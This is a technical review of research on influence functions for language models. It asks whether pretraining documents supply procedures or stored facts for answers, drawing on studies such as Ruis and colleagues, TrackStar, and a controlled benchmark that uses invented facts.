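| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| Factual questions | 7B | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| Factual questions | 35B | 0 of 780 | not applicable |

For the 35B model, 73 percent of the pairs of slope questions score above 0.30, the largest value among some 1,600 comparisons between slope questions and other queries. That is good evidence that slope questions have something in common that other questions lack. But every pair of slope questions calls for the same method, yet 70 of the 190 pairs for the 7B model score no higher than that model's best match between a slope question and a question of another kind. For two-step arithmetic, more than half the pairs fall short of the corresponding threshold. If a shared method were the main source of the scores, it is hard to see why so many pairs that share it would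 look unrelated. Part of the explanation may be that the model does not always apply the same method. In one completion, for example, the 7B model needlessly multiplied a slope by -1.

For linear equations, the paper concludes that "other, more superficial things than procedural knowledge" mainly explain the correlations, and connects this with the 35B model's weaker command of the task. That conclusion is reasonable, but there is evidence against the simplest superficial explanation, that prompts with the same form will have strongly correlated scores. All the linear prompts consist of "Solve for x" followed by an equation, yet their scores did not correlate strongly.

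The correlations also hold only within each task. Slopes and two-step sums both involve subtraction, and the 7B model answered 20 questions of each kind, but the scores for one kind do not correlate with the scores for the other. Documents that teach subtraction in general should have helped with both, so whatever the slope questions share is specific to slope questions. It could be the method of dividing the change in y by the change in x, or the standard way of writing out such a solution. Ruis and colleagues report no sign of the models generalising from one type of reasoning to another.

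### Wording and layout

Questions of the same type tend to get answers that look alike, which is the main difficulty for the procedural interpretation. The paper's appendix includes several pairs that show how much an answer's appearance matters.

| Pair of queries | Model | What the completions share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 - 3) * 12 and (4 - 2) * 15 | 7B | All the wording, and a first step that gives 2 | 0.94 |
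| Slopes through (94, 62), (95, 19) and through (90, 20), (94, 64) | 35B | Everything except the numbers | 0.89 |
| Symbol for gold and name for a housefly larva | 7B | One short sentence ending in a quoted term | 0.63 |
| Slopes through (62, 31), (61, 53) and through (79, 47), (80, 25) | 7B, according to the caption | Method, wording and the answer -22, but not the line breaks | 0.55 |
| (5 + 6) * 10 and (6 + 10) * 6 | 7B | Method and some of the wording | 0.49 |
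| Controls about children on a bus and marbles in a jar | 7B | One short sentence repeating the number in the prompt | 0.38 |
| Controls about a line of slope 6 and two bananas on a tree | 35B | Almost nothing | 0.35 |

The two slope pairs illustrate the objection. The correlation is 0.89 when only the numbers differ, but 0.55 when two solutions use the same formula, wording and answer and one has fewer line breaks. Line breaks have no bearing on how to find a slope, yet the change in layout appears to have removed more than a third of the correlation.

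It is unclear which completion the 0.55 score belongs to, though. The caption assigns the pair to the 7B model, but elsewhere the appendix shows a different 7B completion for the points (79, 47) and (80, 25), one that works through numbered steps. The wording of the pair matches the 35B completions in the 0.89 pair, so the caption may name the wrong model. In that case both pairs come from one model, and the comparison is cleaner than it looks. If the score instead belongs to the completion with numbered steps, the two solutions differ in far more than their line breaks, and the example is much weaker evidence about layout.

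The 0.89 is weaker evidence that the model learned a procedure than it first appears, because the numbers in a question would hardly affect the scores either way. Most digits in a slope solution are copied from the prompt or result from easy subtractions, and such near-certain tokens barely affect the gradient of a log-probability. Copying also depends on the attention layers, which the attribution method holds fixed. Ruis and colleagues similarly suggest that the attention layers may determine what goes on around the numbers. A model that had memorised 64 - 20 = 44 could therefore produce much the same 0.89 as one that had learned to subtract.

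The paper's main text answers the objection by saying that formatting seems to drive some of the correlation and the reasoning procedure most of it. The appendix and the online account give the two factors more equal weight, and say that correlations are highest when format and procedure coincide. The paper's chief evidence is that the control queries mostly correlate with nothing. The reasoning controls have an average correlation with one another of 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.10 for the 35B.

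The controls show that a shared topic and a shared instruction to think step by step do not produce correlations of 0.32, let alone 0.9. But a control answer contains no worked solution, so it cannot be laid out like one. The completion to the control with slope -22, for example, repeats the given slope three times and mentions in passing that a slope is a change in y over a change in x. Both explanations predict that such a text will correlate weakly with a page of steps and substitutions, because it shares neither the steps nor the layout.

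The paper's other reply is the pair about the line and the bananas. One completion is a short explanation of slopes and the other is a single sentence, yet the correlation is still 0.35, so formatting cannot fully explain it. That is fair, but neither question requires a procedure, so procedure cannot explain the 0.35 either. Most of it comes from documents with negative scores, among which the correlation is 0.44, compared with about 0.2 among documents with positive scores. The paper speculates that some documents generally make completions of this sort less likely.

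The appendix doesn't compare completions that share a layout but use different methods. One could ask for the midpoint between two points as well as the slope, and have the model answer both in the same sequence of formula, substitution and result. If layout drives the correlation, slope and midpoint completions should correlate nearly as well as two slope completions. One could also score the same slope question answered in several layouts. A rougher check needs no new scores. Ruis and colleagues have released the queries, the completions and all the correlations between them, so anyone can plot the correlation of each slope pair against the amount of text its two completions share, and see how much correlation remains when they share little.

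Changing the measurement function would address the problem more directly. Sindlinger and colleagues object that in studies of this kind, including that of Ruis and colleagues, a high score on a query with some property may come from another feature that occurs alongside it. In their experiments on grammar, they scored each document on a correct sentence and on a near-identical incorrect one, and ranked documents by the difference. For two of their four grammatical phenomena, the score on the correct sentence alone gave a fairly similar ranking. For the other two, they needed the subtraction to find the relevant documents.

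The same idea applies to slopes. The completion for (90, 20) and (94, 64) divides 44 by 4 and gets 11, and its twin would use the same words but divide 4 by 44. The measurement would be the log-probability of the correct completion minus that of the twin. A document that makes this style of solution more likely raises both terms by similar amounts, so its effect largely cancels, while the effect remains for a document that favors dividing the change in y by the change in x over the reverse. The cancellation would not be perfect, because every token after the wrong division has a slightly different context, but the result would be much closer to a measurement of the method.

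Other work suggests that a text's surface features generally account for a limited part of its influence scores. Kowal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the most influential examples for a language task often shared many words with the test input. Kou and colleagues split the influence of each fine-tuning example among its tokens and found that in mathematics the most influential tokens were words that connect one step of reasoning to the next. This is consistent with both accounts, since words like "therefore" are part of both the style and the logic of a worked solution.

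In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts on varied topics, once by EK-FAC influence score and once by BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. For OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the two rankings shared 11 percent of their top 100 documents, compared with about 0.1 percent for unrelated rankings. The overlap with BM25 fell to about 1 percent when they estimated influence with simple products of gradients, which leave out the curvature that EK-FAC approximates. In their experiments, then, the better estimate of influence agreed more with word matching. Depending on the prompt, the EK-FAC and BM25 rankings ranged from almost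 identical to having nothing in common.

So word matching finds far more influential documents than chance would, but most influential documents are not the closest matches in vocabulary. This does not settle the question for slopes, because BM25 ignores line breaks and word order, the features that the 0.55 pair gives reason to suspect.

### The documents at the top

A correlation doesn't show what the documents contain, so Ruis and colleagues also read the highest-scoring ones, after dividing the scores by gradient size to filter out noise.

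For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B, the top 100 documents (0.002 percent of the ranking) include at least one that shows how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. One is a JavaScript function that takes the coordinates of two points, calculates the slope and returns the equation of the line. Another is a multiple-choice question whose correct option is the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). There are 20 such documents altogether, 7 with code and 13 with equations.

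These pages about slopes appear far too often for chance, 38 times in the top 100 lists of the 7B model and 51 times in those of the 35B. The paper does not report how many pages about slopes the whole sample contains, but suppose it were 10,000, or one document in 500. A random top 100 would then contain 0.2 of them on average, and 20 random lists would contain 4. This evidence does not depend on the correlations, and it gives the procedural reading support that they cannot provide alone, because the documents contain the method itself.

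Documents repeat more often for the 35B model, whose 51 appearances come from just 8 documents, more than six each. The 7B model's 38 appearances come from 18 documents, about two each. This difference matches the stronger correlations among the 35B model's slope scores. Documents also repeat for two-step arithmetic, where a sheet of worked solutions on the order of operations is among the top 10 documents for 11 of the 20 sums.

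Topic could still explain part of this. A page that explains how to find a slope also uses the words "slope", "line" and "points" many times, and the paper does not report whether the same pages rank high for the controls about slopes. If they do, the pages may rank high because of their subject. If they rank high only when the model has to work out a slope, that would be strong evidence that the method they teach matters. The paper ranks the same documents for both sets of queries, so the scores needed for this comparison exist.

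For a broader picture, the authors paired each reasoning query with its top 500 documents and had Command R+, a larger Cohere model, choose labels from a list to describe how query and document were related. That makes 10,000 pairs per task, and a pair can have several labels. The results vary a good deal by task:

- Two-step arithmetic (7B): similar arithmetic on other numbers, 4,691 times, and code containing arithmetic, 4,038 times. Similar arithmetic on similar numbers came up only 2,246 times.
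- Slopes (7B): similar arithmetic on similar numbers, 7,312 times. The label for mathematics that calculates the slope between two points came up 2,490 times, and the one for code that does so 1,633 times.
- Linear equations (35B): mathematics that contains linear equations without solving them, 13,434 times. Mathematics that solves such an equation came up 2,415 times.

(Counts can exceed 10,000 because the authors merged some labels.)

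The arithmetic counts best fit the idea that the model learned a procedure, because documents that do the same operations on much larger or smaller numbers can hardly be supplying the answers. For linear equations, however, most of the labels describe pages that contain equations but no solution. Such pages are hard to describe as teaching a procedure, which is consistent with what the authors concede about that task.

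The labels are imprecise, however. Command R+ assigned "reasoning traces" to almost every document, so the authors discarded that label. They report no counts for randomly chosen documents, which would show how readily the model assigns the other labels. For the 7B slope questions, Command R+ assigned "similar formatting" 4,675 times, nearly twice as often as the label for mathematics that calculates a slope between two points. Some of the most influential documents also have no visible connection to the question. For one slope question put to the 35B model, the most influential document is a web page about a 1946 lunar eclipse as seen from an atoll in Kiribati. The authors found seemingly irrelevant documents more often with the 35B model than with the 7B, and cannot tell whether these are noise or really influence the completion.

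### Code at both ends of the ranking

Among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions, pages from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites with a large programming section, are 50 times as common as in the training data for the 7B model and 62 times as common for the 35B. A source called Math & Trivia is over-represented by factors of 24 and 21. Between the top 5,000 and the top 50,000 documents, other code is about twice as common as in the training data for reasoning questions, but only half as common for factual questions. The over-represented sources for factual questions are Wikipedia (by factors of 5 and 6) and, again, Math & Trivia (27 and 16).

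It is hard to conclude from this analysis that code teaches models to reason, because code is common at both ends of the ranking. The bottom, which holds the documents that make the completions less likely, has almost the same mix of sources as the top. Ruis and colleagues also sorted by content the 500 documents that appear most often in the 7B model's top 5,000 lists for reasoning questions, and did the same for the bottom 5,000. Code was the great majority in both groups but a small minority among random documents. So code pushes the likelihood of these completions up and down more than other text does. Very large gradients probably don't explain this, since the analysis divides by gradient size. More probably, the gradients of code documents point along directions that matter for mathematical text, sometimes with it and sometimes against it. For example, a program that calculates a slope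 might make the formula more likely, while another might make semicolons and variable names more likely where the completion has a sentence. Ruis and colleagues do not determine which code helps and which hurts.

Another difficulty is that code and StackExchange are also over-represented for the reasoning controls, which need no calculation. Their influence therefore cannot be due only to the procedures they contain. It may come from the general register of technical explanation, or from the instruction to think step by step. The sources that do differ between real questions and controls are arXiv, which is more over-represented for the reasoning questions than for their controls, and Wikipedia, which is more over-represented for the factual questions than for theirs. The Wikipedia difference makes sense, because Wikipedia has an article on Everest and none on Wirtu. By the same logic, arXiv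 papers may contain something useful for answering the reasoning questions but not their controls, though Ruis suggests this only tentatively.

Kou and colleagues found some evidence that code is also useful in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of mathematics and programming examples, then scored each example's influence on the model's correct answers to school word problems. Most of the highest-scoring examples were mathematics, but a substantial number of programming examples also scored fairly high. Because they considered only examples with positive scores, their result cannot show whether other programming examples had negative scores, as some do in the rankings of Ruis and colleagues.

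### The same question put to both models

The 7B and 35B models share 36 prompts, 20 about slopes and 16 factual. For each prompt, Ruis and colleagues correlated the 5 million documents' scores under one model with their scores under the other. The correlations average 0.02 overall and 0.03 for the slope questions. The highest, 0.19, is for a question about the capital of Belgium, which the two models answered in identical words. All the others are below 0.11.

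This result is striking because the two models have the same training data. The authors take it to mean that the 35B model relies on very different documents, and connect it with Grosse and colleagues' finding that influential documents become more abstractly related to the query as models grow. That may be right, but the rankings agree more at the very top than the averages suggest. Of the 20 documents that explain slopes, 6 appear in the top 100 lists of both models. Two rankings can agree on a few highly relevant pages and still differ on millions of others whose scores are close to zero.

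The near-zero correlation between models is also a reason for caution about the high correlations within a model. When the scores for two slope queries to the 35B model correlate at 0.89, both sets of scores use the same document gradients and the same curvature estimate. They share any errors in these, so their agreement cannot reveal such errors. Agreement between the 7B and 35B models would be a more independent check, but there is almost none. How worrying that is depends on how much two models of the same size would agree. Two 7B models trained on identical data with different random seeds might agree no better than the 7B and 35B models do. Ruis and colleagues had one model of each size, so they could not separate the effect of size from the effect of the training run.

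## Factual answers and documents that state the fact

When the 7B model gives Everest's height as 29,029 feet, one can ask two things about any pretraining document: whether it states that height, and whether a little more weight on it would make the model's answer more likely. Reading the document is enough to settle whether it states the height. Its influence depends on the model as well. A page that gives the height may have almost no effect on a model that has met the number thousands of times. A page that never mentions the height, but often has the words "the highest mountain in the world", may have more. (Papers on tracing facts sometimes use "attribution" only for finding documents that state the fact, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

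If factual answers come from documents that state the fact, those documents should also be influential. How far this holds depends on how one searches for the documents.

### The search for answers

For each query, Ruis and colleagues listed keywords that a document containing the answer should include. The keywords for the Everest question were "tallest", "highest", "Mount Everest", "29029" and "8848". For the reasoning questions, a program generated dozens of keywords, including single numbers, partial sums and versions in words. Ruis and colleagues read every keyword match in the top 100 documents by hand. They then asked Command R+ to look for the answer in each of the top 500 documents, which are 0.01 percent of the sample, and checked its positive results themselves. A factual answer had to appear whole in one document, but a reasoning answer could be spread across documents. For example,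 one document with 7 - 4 = 3 and another with 3 * 7 = 21 together counted as an answer.

The search found the answer for 55 percent of the 7B model's factual questions and 30 percent of the 35B model's. For the reasoning questions it found two answers with the 7B model, both pieced together from separate documents, and none with the 35B. (The paper prints the two as 7.4 percent, which is 2 out of the 27 questions that the 7B model apparently got right, rather than 2 out of 40. If the factual percentages also cover only correct answers, 55 percent means 11 questions out of 20 and 30 percent means 6.)

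Sindlinger and colleagues cite the same figures as a disappointing result for influence functions, because documents that support a fact reach the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. But a miss can have two causes other than a failure of the method. First, the rankings cover only a sample of the corpus, which may not contain the fact. Ruis and colleagues think this is why the 35B model did worse, since its questions were more obscure (one asks when the Beinecke Library opened). Second, half of the factual completions are wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect a page with the correct answer to make a wrong completion more likely.

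### What the Everest documents contain

The answer to the Everest question appears in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7. The top document is a list of general trivia whose fifth item asks for the highest mountain in the world and gives the height as 8,848 meters (29,029 feet).

That looks like a clear case of a model drawing on a page that states the fact, but the page also matches the query's form, a short question followed by a one-sentence answer. The page is among the top 10 documents for 4 of the 40 factual queries. One of the other three asks for the largest ocean, which the page also answers. The paper does not report whether the page answers the remaining two. If it does not, its form must account for some of its influence.

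Other examples are harder to explain by the document's form. For the 35B model's answer that a housefly larva is a maggot, a pest-control company's page ranks 6th, and that page is in the top 10 for no other query. Some influential documents are not in English. One for Everest is a Portuguese news item about a 19-year-old climber, which has little in common with the English answer except the fact, mentioned in passing, that the mountain is 8,848 meters high and the highest in the world. One for the capital of Belgium is a French report on a political crisis that refers to "la capitale bilingue, Bruxelles". The search found such documents 8 times for the 7B model and 4 times for the 35B, but only where a keyword happened to be the same in both languages, so it probably missed many.

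Even a page that states the fact may support only part of a completion. One version of the Everest answer in the appendix gives the height as 8,849 meters (29,029 feet). The figure in meters comes from a survey that China and Nepal announced in 2020, and it equals about 29,032 feet, so the model has combined a new figure in meters with an old one in feet. The trivia list supports only the figure in feet.

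A document can also contain an answer but be influential for some other reason. The sheet of worked solutions on the order of operations ranks second for (5 - 3) * 12, and it contains the first step, because one solution simplifies 2(5 - 3) to 2(2). But the sheet ranks high for about half of the sums, most of which don't require 5 - 3, so its influence is unlikely to depend on that subtraction.

### Answers outside the top 500

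An answer can be missing from the top 500 documents because it isn't in the sample, or because the documents that contain it have little influence. Ruis and colleagues tried to rule out the first explanation by searching a random subset of the 5 million sampled documents, but they don't give the size of the subset. For the 7B model's arithmetic, they found documents outside the top 500 that contain the answer to a step for 13 of the 20 questions, and the full answer for one. For slopes and linear equations together, they found answers to only three steps.

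This limits what the search can show about reasoning. Calculations like 7 - 4 = 3 are common, so it is some evidence against retrieval that documents containing them rarely rank high. A slope question may need 47 - 28 = 19 and then 19 / -19, and the sample may contain few documents with those calculations. Documents missing from the sample cannot rank high even if the model relies on retrieval, so the evidence against retrieval comes mostly from 20 arithmetic questions put to one model.

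The appendix combines the searches and counts how many of the documents with an answer lie in the top 0.02 percent of the ranking:

| Model | Kind of document | Found | In the top 0.02 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Contains the answer to a reasoning step | 43 | 9 |
| 7B | Contains the answer to a factual question | 73 | 35 |
| 35B | Contains the answer to a reasoning step | 7 | 4 |
| 35B | Contains the answer to a factual question | 17 | 15 |

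For the 7B model, 48 percent of the documents found with a factual answer (35 of 73) were in the top 500 lists, as were 21 percent of those found with a reasoning step (9 of 43). These percentages overstate the chance that such a document is highly influential, because the search covered every document in the top 500 lists but only a random part of the rest. If that part were a tenth, for example, the 38 factual documents found outside the lists would represent about 380, and the 34 reasoning documents about 340. The true shares would then be about 8 percent (35 of 415) and 3 percent (9 of 349).

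The odds of lying in the top are 35 to 38 for facts and 9 to 34 for reasoning steps, so the factual odds are about 3.5 times as high. This ratio does not depend on the size of the subset, because changing the size would scale both odds by the same factor. The true ratio may well be higher, since a sum in a page of numbers is easier to overlook than the word "maggot", and the search of the random subset therefore probably missed more reasoning steps than facts. For the 35B model, the counts are too small to be reliable. A gap as large as 4 of 7 against 15 of 17 would occur by chance about one time in eight.

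A strict cutoff at the top 500 documents also hides how far below it a document ranks. For the question (5 + 4) * 2, a forum post about number puzzles that contains the reasoning step 4 + 5 = 9 misses the cutoff but ranks 2,140th out of 5 million, which is still very high. The only full answer found outside the top 500 was spread over two documents, and their ranks show that a document can contain part of an answer without having much positive influence on it. One ranks 896,542nd. The other ranks 4,997,351st, among the 2,650 documents that do most to make the completion less likely.

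### Tracing facts through a whole pretraining corpus

Sampling is unnecessary if there is enough compute to score the whole corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the English part of C4, a public collection of web text. They scored all 365 million of its passages, which total 160 billion tokens, for thousands of facts.

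Their method, TrackStar, is a relative of the influence formula with changes that make this possible. For a text z, which may be a query or a training passage, they compute

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z) / √V]

The gradient of the loss is first divided by √V, the typical size of each parameter's gradient as the optimizer recorded it during training, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate. P is a random projection that shrinks the result to 65,536 numbers, so that the researchers can store one vector per passage and reuse it for any later query. The stored vectors still take up 87 terabytes. R is an estimate of curvature built from the shrunken gradients. The score is the cosine of the angle between G(query) and G(passage). Both vectors include a factor of R^(−1/2), so their product contains R⁻¹, which serves as the inverse Hessian. Unlike the EK-FAC studies, this study includes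 the attention layers.

All the queries in a task share a template, such as "... is located in the following country:", and passages that resemble the template tend to rank high for every query. Chang and colleagues therefore build R partly from the queries' own gradients, which gives less weight to the directions the queries have in common. This has much the same purpose as subtracting a near-identical wrong completion, as proposed for slopes.

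The study uses the direct-answer measure. Each of the 5,415 queries is a prompt like "Carleton College is located in the following country:" with the correct answer as its completion, whether or not the model would have given it. The 8B model gets 32 percent of such facts right. The researchers chose the facts from a database of Wikipedia statements so that rare and common facts have similar weight.

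They evaluated the top passages in two ways. For factual support, a second model judged whether each passage states the fact, and hand checks found error rates of 11 to 13 percent in its judgments. Recall at 10 is the share of facts with at least one supporting passage in the top 10, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average across facts of 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting passage. For influence, they trained the finished model for a single step on one retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They call this a tail-patch and average the change over the top 10 passages.

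| Ranking method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 | Change in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| Gecko (similarity of text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| Product of gradients | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 points |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

Word matching is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, yet training on TrackStar's passages raises the probability of the answer more than 2.5 times as much. A smaller experiment used 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with the ones that state each fact already marked. A training step on a marked sentence raised the probability of the answer by 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.90 for a sentence TrackStar chose.

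Ranking passages by the plain product of gradients does very badly on the tail-patch (+0.04 points), because it mostly retrieves long, irrelevant passages with huge gradients. This suggests that the tail-patch doesn't favor gradient methods by construction, even though a training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient and so produces a change that is, to a first approximation, a product of gradients. Chang and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that scaling the gradients to length one improves the tail-patch score at all, and concluded that the scaling removes noise.

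The tail-patch is also limited because it tests the finished model. If the model already learned a fact from a sentence, another training step on that sentence may have little effect. In the Wikipedia experiment, a training step on a marked sentence raised the probability by 1.10 points for facts the model got wrong but only 0.32 for those it already got right. So a small tail-patch does not show that a sentence was unimportant during training.

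As the models got larger and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, so the gap between influence and factual support narrowed. The researchers take this to mean that better models rely more on text that contains the fact. The 35B Cohere model had fewer answers among its influential documents than the 7B, but this does not really conflict with the TrackStar result, because most of the 35B's factual questions were different from the 7B's and apparently harder. Comparing the two Cohere models only on the questions both answered would be fairer.

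### Documents that reinforce a guess

Many of TrackStar's highest-ranked passages do not state the fact. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40 percent of the top 10 passages state the fact, and another 40 percent match at least part of one entity's name. Chang and colleagues suggest that many of the others raise the model's prior, the probability it gives to an answer before accounting for the details of the question.

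Their examples show several ways this can work:

- For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. It supports the relation between a place and a person's name.
- For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage is about a professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The second is a comment on a song that has "Addis Ababa" in its title.
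- For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which Dutch is a good guess.
- For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage is the listing of a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

Some passages are plain noise. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded is a podcast page about games and comics.

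Partial matches are more common for rare facts, where the model may be guessing a nationality or a city from a name. This fits other work that Sindlinger and colleagues summarise. Models answer questions about two entities more accurately the more often they occur together in pretraining, and models are biased towards learning which names go together rather than how they are related. A model can also recall a fact whose entities never occur together in its training data, which one study attributes to priors and transfer from related facts.

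The share of top passages that state the fact drops for facts with 10,000 or more co-occurrences, although one would expect the most frequent facts to have the most supporting passages. Some of these facts are bad data, such as a question about the country of a place called "City". The researchers also suspect saturation, since the model learned these facts early and their gradients are now tiny. Everest's height is a fact of this type, and four of the top seven documents in its EK-FAC ranking state it, which is a point in the ranking's favor.

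Wrong answers can have supporting documents too. The 8B model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and TrackStar found a passage stating the model's answer in 28.5 percent of those cases. Many of these answers were right in another sense. For instance, the model said Ricky Gervais was an actor, while the database lists him as a comedian. More often, the top passages were only partial matches, as one would expect if the model had guessed.

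### Invented facts

In a real corpus, nobody knows which documents a model learned a fact from, because many state it and others imply it. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on documents about things they invented. Those documents are therefore the only possible source of a correct answer.

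One task, Function Bindings, teaches the model that a made-up function always returns the same value. Both are new tokens added to the vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a set of software tests. The other task, Rule Routings, teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch and one without goes to Cedar, whatever its other properties. The queries use wording that appears in none of the documents, and every answer is a single token.

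The researchers varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. In another version of Function Bindings, they added a distractor for each document, a one-line text that copies the query's wording and ends in the correct value but names a different function. They measured Recall@N, the share of a fact's N documents that rank in the top N. Random ranking gives a Recall@N of about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

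Documents were harder to find when more of them stated the same fact. On Function Bindings, recall for EK-FAC fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with fifty, and recall for TRAK, a method that compares compressed log-odds gradients, fell from 0.88 to 0.07. Most other gradient methods had low recall throughout. BM25 found nearly all the documents, but the task is easy for it because the name of an invented function appears only in the documents about it.

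It is not entirely clear why repetition hurts. If fifty documents state a fact, the model could learn it without any one of them, so each should have little influence. But the number of training steps was the same at every N, so the model saw each document 200 times when N was 1 and only 4 times when N was 50. Weaker memorization of each document may explain some of the fall.

The paper also stresses a third factor, which it calls dilution. Only a handful of a document's roughly 240 tokens state the fact, but the score averages over all of them. The trained model also predicts those few tokens almost with certainty, so the factor 1 − p nearly removes them from the document's gradient. In one Rule Routings document, the largest contributions under the usual loss came from the names of the objects, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds in place of log-probability, the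 largest contributions came from the names of the queues, and the document rose to 12th.

Yu and colleagues combine this change with a second one, in which a document's score is the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. The table gives recall averaged over the different values of N, before and after both changes:

| Method | Function Bindings | With distractors | Rule Routings |
|---|---|---|---|
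| Product of gradients | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar, simplified | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 (no change applies) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The ten-token average matters because the distractors are only about 12 tokens long, so averaging over a whole document favors them. With log-odds but no token selection, EK-FAC had a recall of 0.18 when it averaged over each document and 0.99 when it summed. The rules remain hard for every gradient method.

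These gains are compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that the choice between log-probability and log-odds makes almost no difference (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.295 against 0.293). Chang and colleagues multiplied the log-odds gradient by p − 1 for each token, which turns it back into the gradient of the ordinary loss, so their two scores should be nearly identical. Yu and colleagues get their gains by leaving this factor out.

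A log-odds score does not estimate the effect of extra weight on a document, because that weight acts through the ordinary loss. The score is better thought of as a way to find text the model has already absorbed, since a token that states a fact may have a tiny loss gradient now because the model learned from it earlier. Cohere's rankings used the ordinary loss for their documents, so they may have missed documents that state a fact or the answer to a sum.

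### Removing the documents that state a fact

Finding the documents that state a fact is useful only if those documents affect the model's answers. Yu and colleagues tested whether they do, using an older benchmark with real facts. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples from Wikipedia and chose 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. The benchmark marks 11,522 of the examples as stating one of these facts. They removed various sets of 11,522 examples, fine-tuned again from the start, and compared accuracy on the 50 facts with that of models fine-tuned on all the examples.

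| Examples removed | Share of the marked examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the marked examples | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| BM25's top choices | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| EK-FAC's top choices, ordinary loss | 17% | 30 points | 11 points |
| EK-FAC's top choices, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 points | 14 points |

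The model kept most of the facts without any of the marked examples. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest made it lose far more, even though most of the marked examples remained. The result for the marked examples comes from only three training runs, but the difference between 9 points and 46 is too large for the small number of runs to explain.

Some of the surviving knowledge may come from sentences that state a fact but aren't marked as doing so, because a program annotated the benchmark and Chang and colleagues report that annotations from the same database miss many statements. The last column points to another source. The examples that EK-FAC picked also supported other facts of the same type, so some of them probably taught the model what kind of answer a relation calls for, as the sentence about Gerlaw City might for Disneyland. A model can learn that a blank after "was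 born in" takes a city, and which cities are likely, without learning where a particular person was born. This is closer to learning a procedure for answering, which these models also needed for facts.

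## Tracing the separate steps of a chain of thought

Solving a problem takes facts as well as a procedure. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave a school problem about sheep to OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote 4 x 20 = 80 and 2 x 80 = 160, then added the sheep in the three cities to get 260.

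The steps of this answer probably have different sources. The model copied the 20 from the prompt. It turned "4 times as many" into a multiplication, which looks like applying a rule. It may have recalled 4 x 20 = 80 as a stored fact. Phrases like "Together, they have" are so common in worked solutions that they may not reflect any reasoning. A score for the whole completion sums the influence on all these parts, so a times table, a page on ratios and a page of worked solutions about apples could get the same score for unrelated reasons.

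### Splitting the completion and splitting the document

An influence score multiplies two gradients, one from the completion and one from the document, with the inverse Hessian between them. Each gradient is a sum over tokens. Write f_s for the log-probability of token s of the completion, given everything before it, and L_t for the loss on token t of the document. Then

score = Σ_s Σ_t −∇f_sᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_t

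So the score of one document for one completion is the sum of a table, with a row for each token of the completion and a column for each token of the document. Here is such a table for the sheep problem and a page of worked solutions, with invented numbers and the tokens grouped:

| Part of the completion | Document's wording | Document's calculations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
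| The two products | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| The final sum | 0.001 | -0.002 | -0.001 |
| Total | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

Each row total is the document's influence on one part of the answer, and the row totals add up to the full-completion score, just as the trace and answer scores do. Each column total is the influence of one part of the document on the whole answer. The rows show that the page mainly makes the wording more likely and slightly lowers the probability of the correct sum. The score of 0.025 alone could be misread as evidence that the page taught the model to solve such problems, and the column totals would not correct this because they cover the whole answer at once.

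Splitting the query takes more memory, because each step needs its own stored gradient. Ruis and colleagues could fit about 80 questions into memory, so dividing every completion into five steps would leave room for 16 questions. Splitting the document needs no extra queries. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a paper on a software library for attribution, shows how to compute the contribution of each position in a document from quantities that K-FAC and EK-FAC already use to score the document. Grosse and colleagues and Kou and colleagues split documents but left completions whole. Yu and colleagues used one-token answers, which cannot be split.

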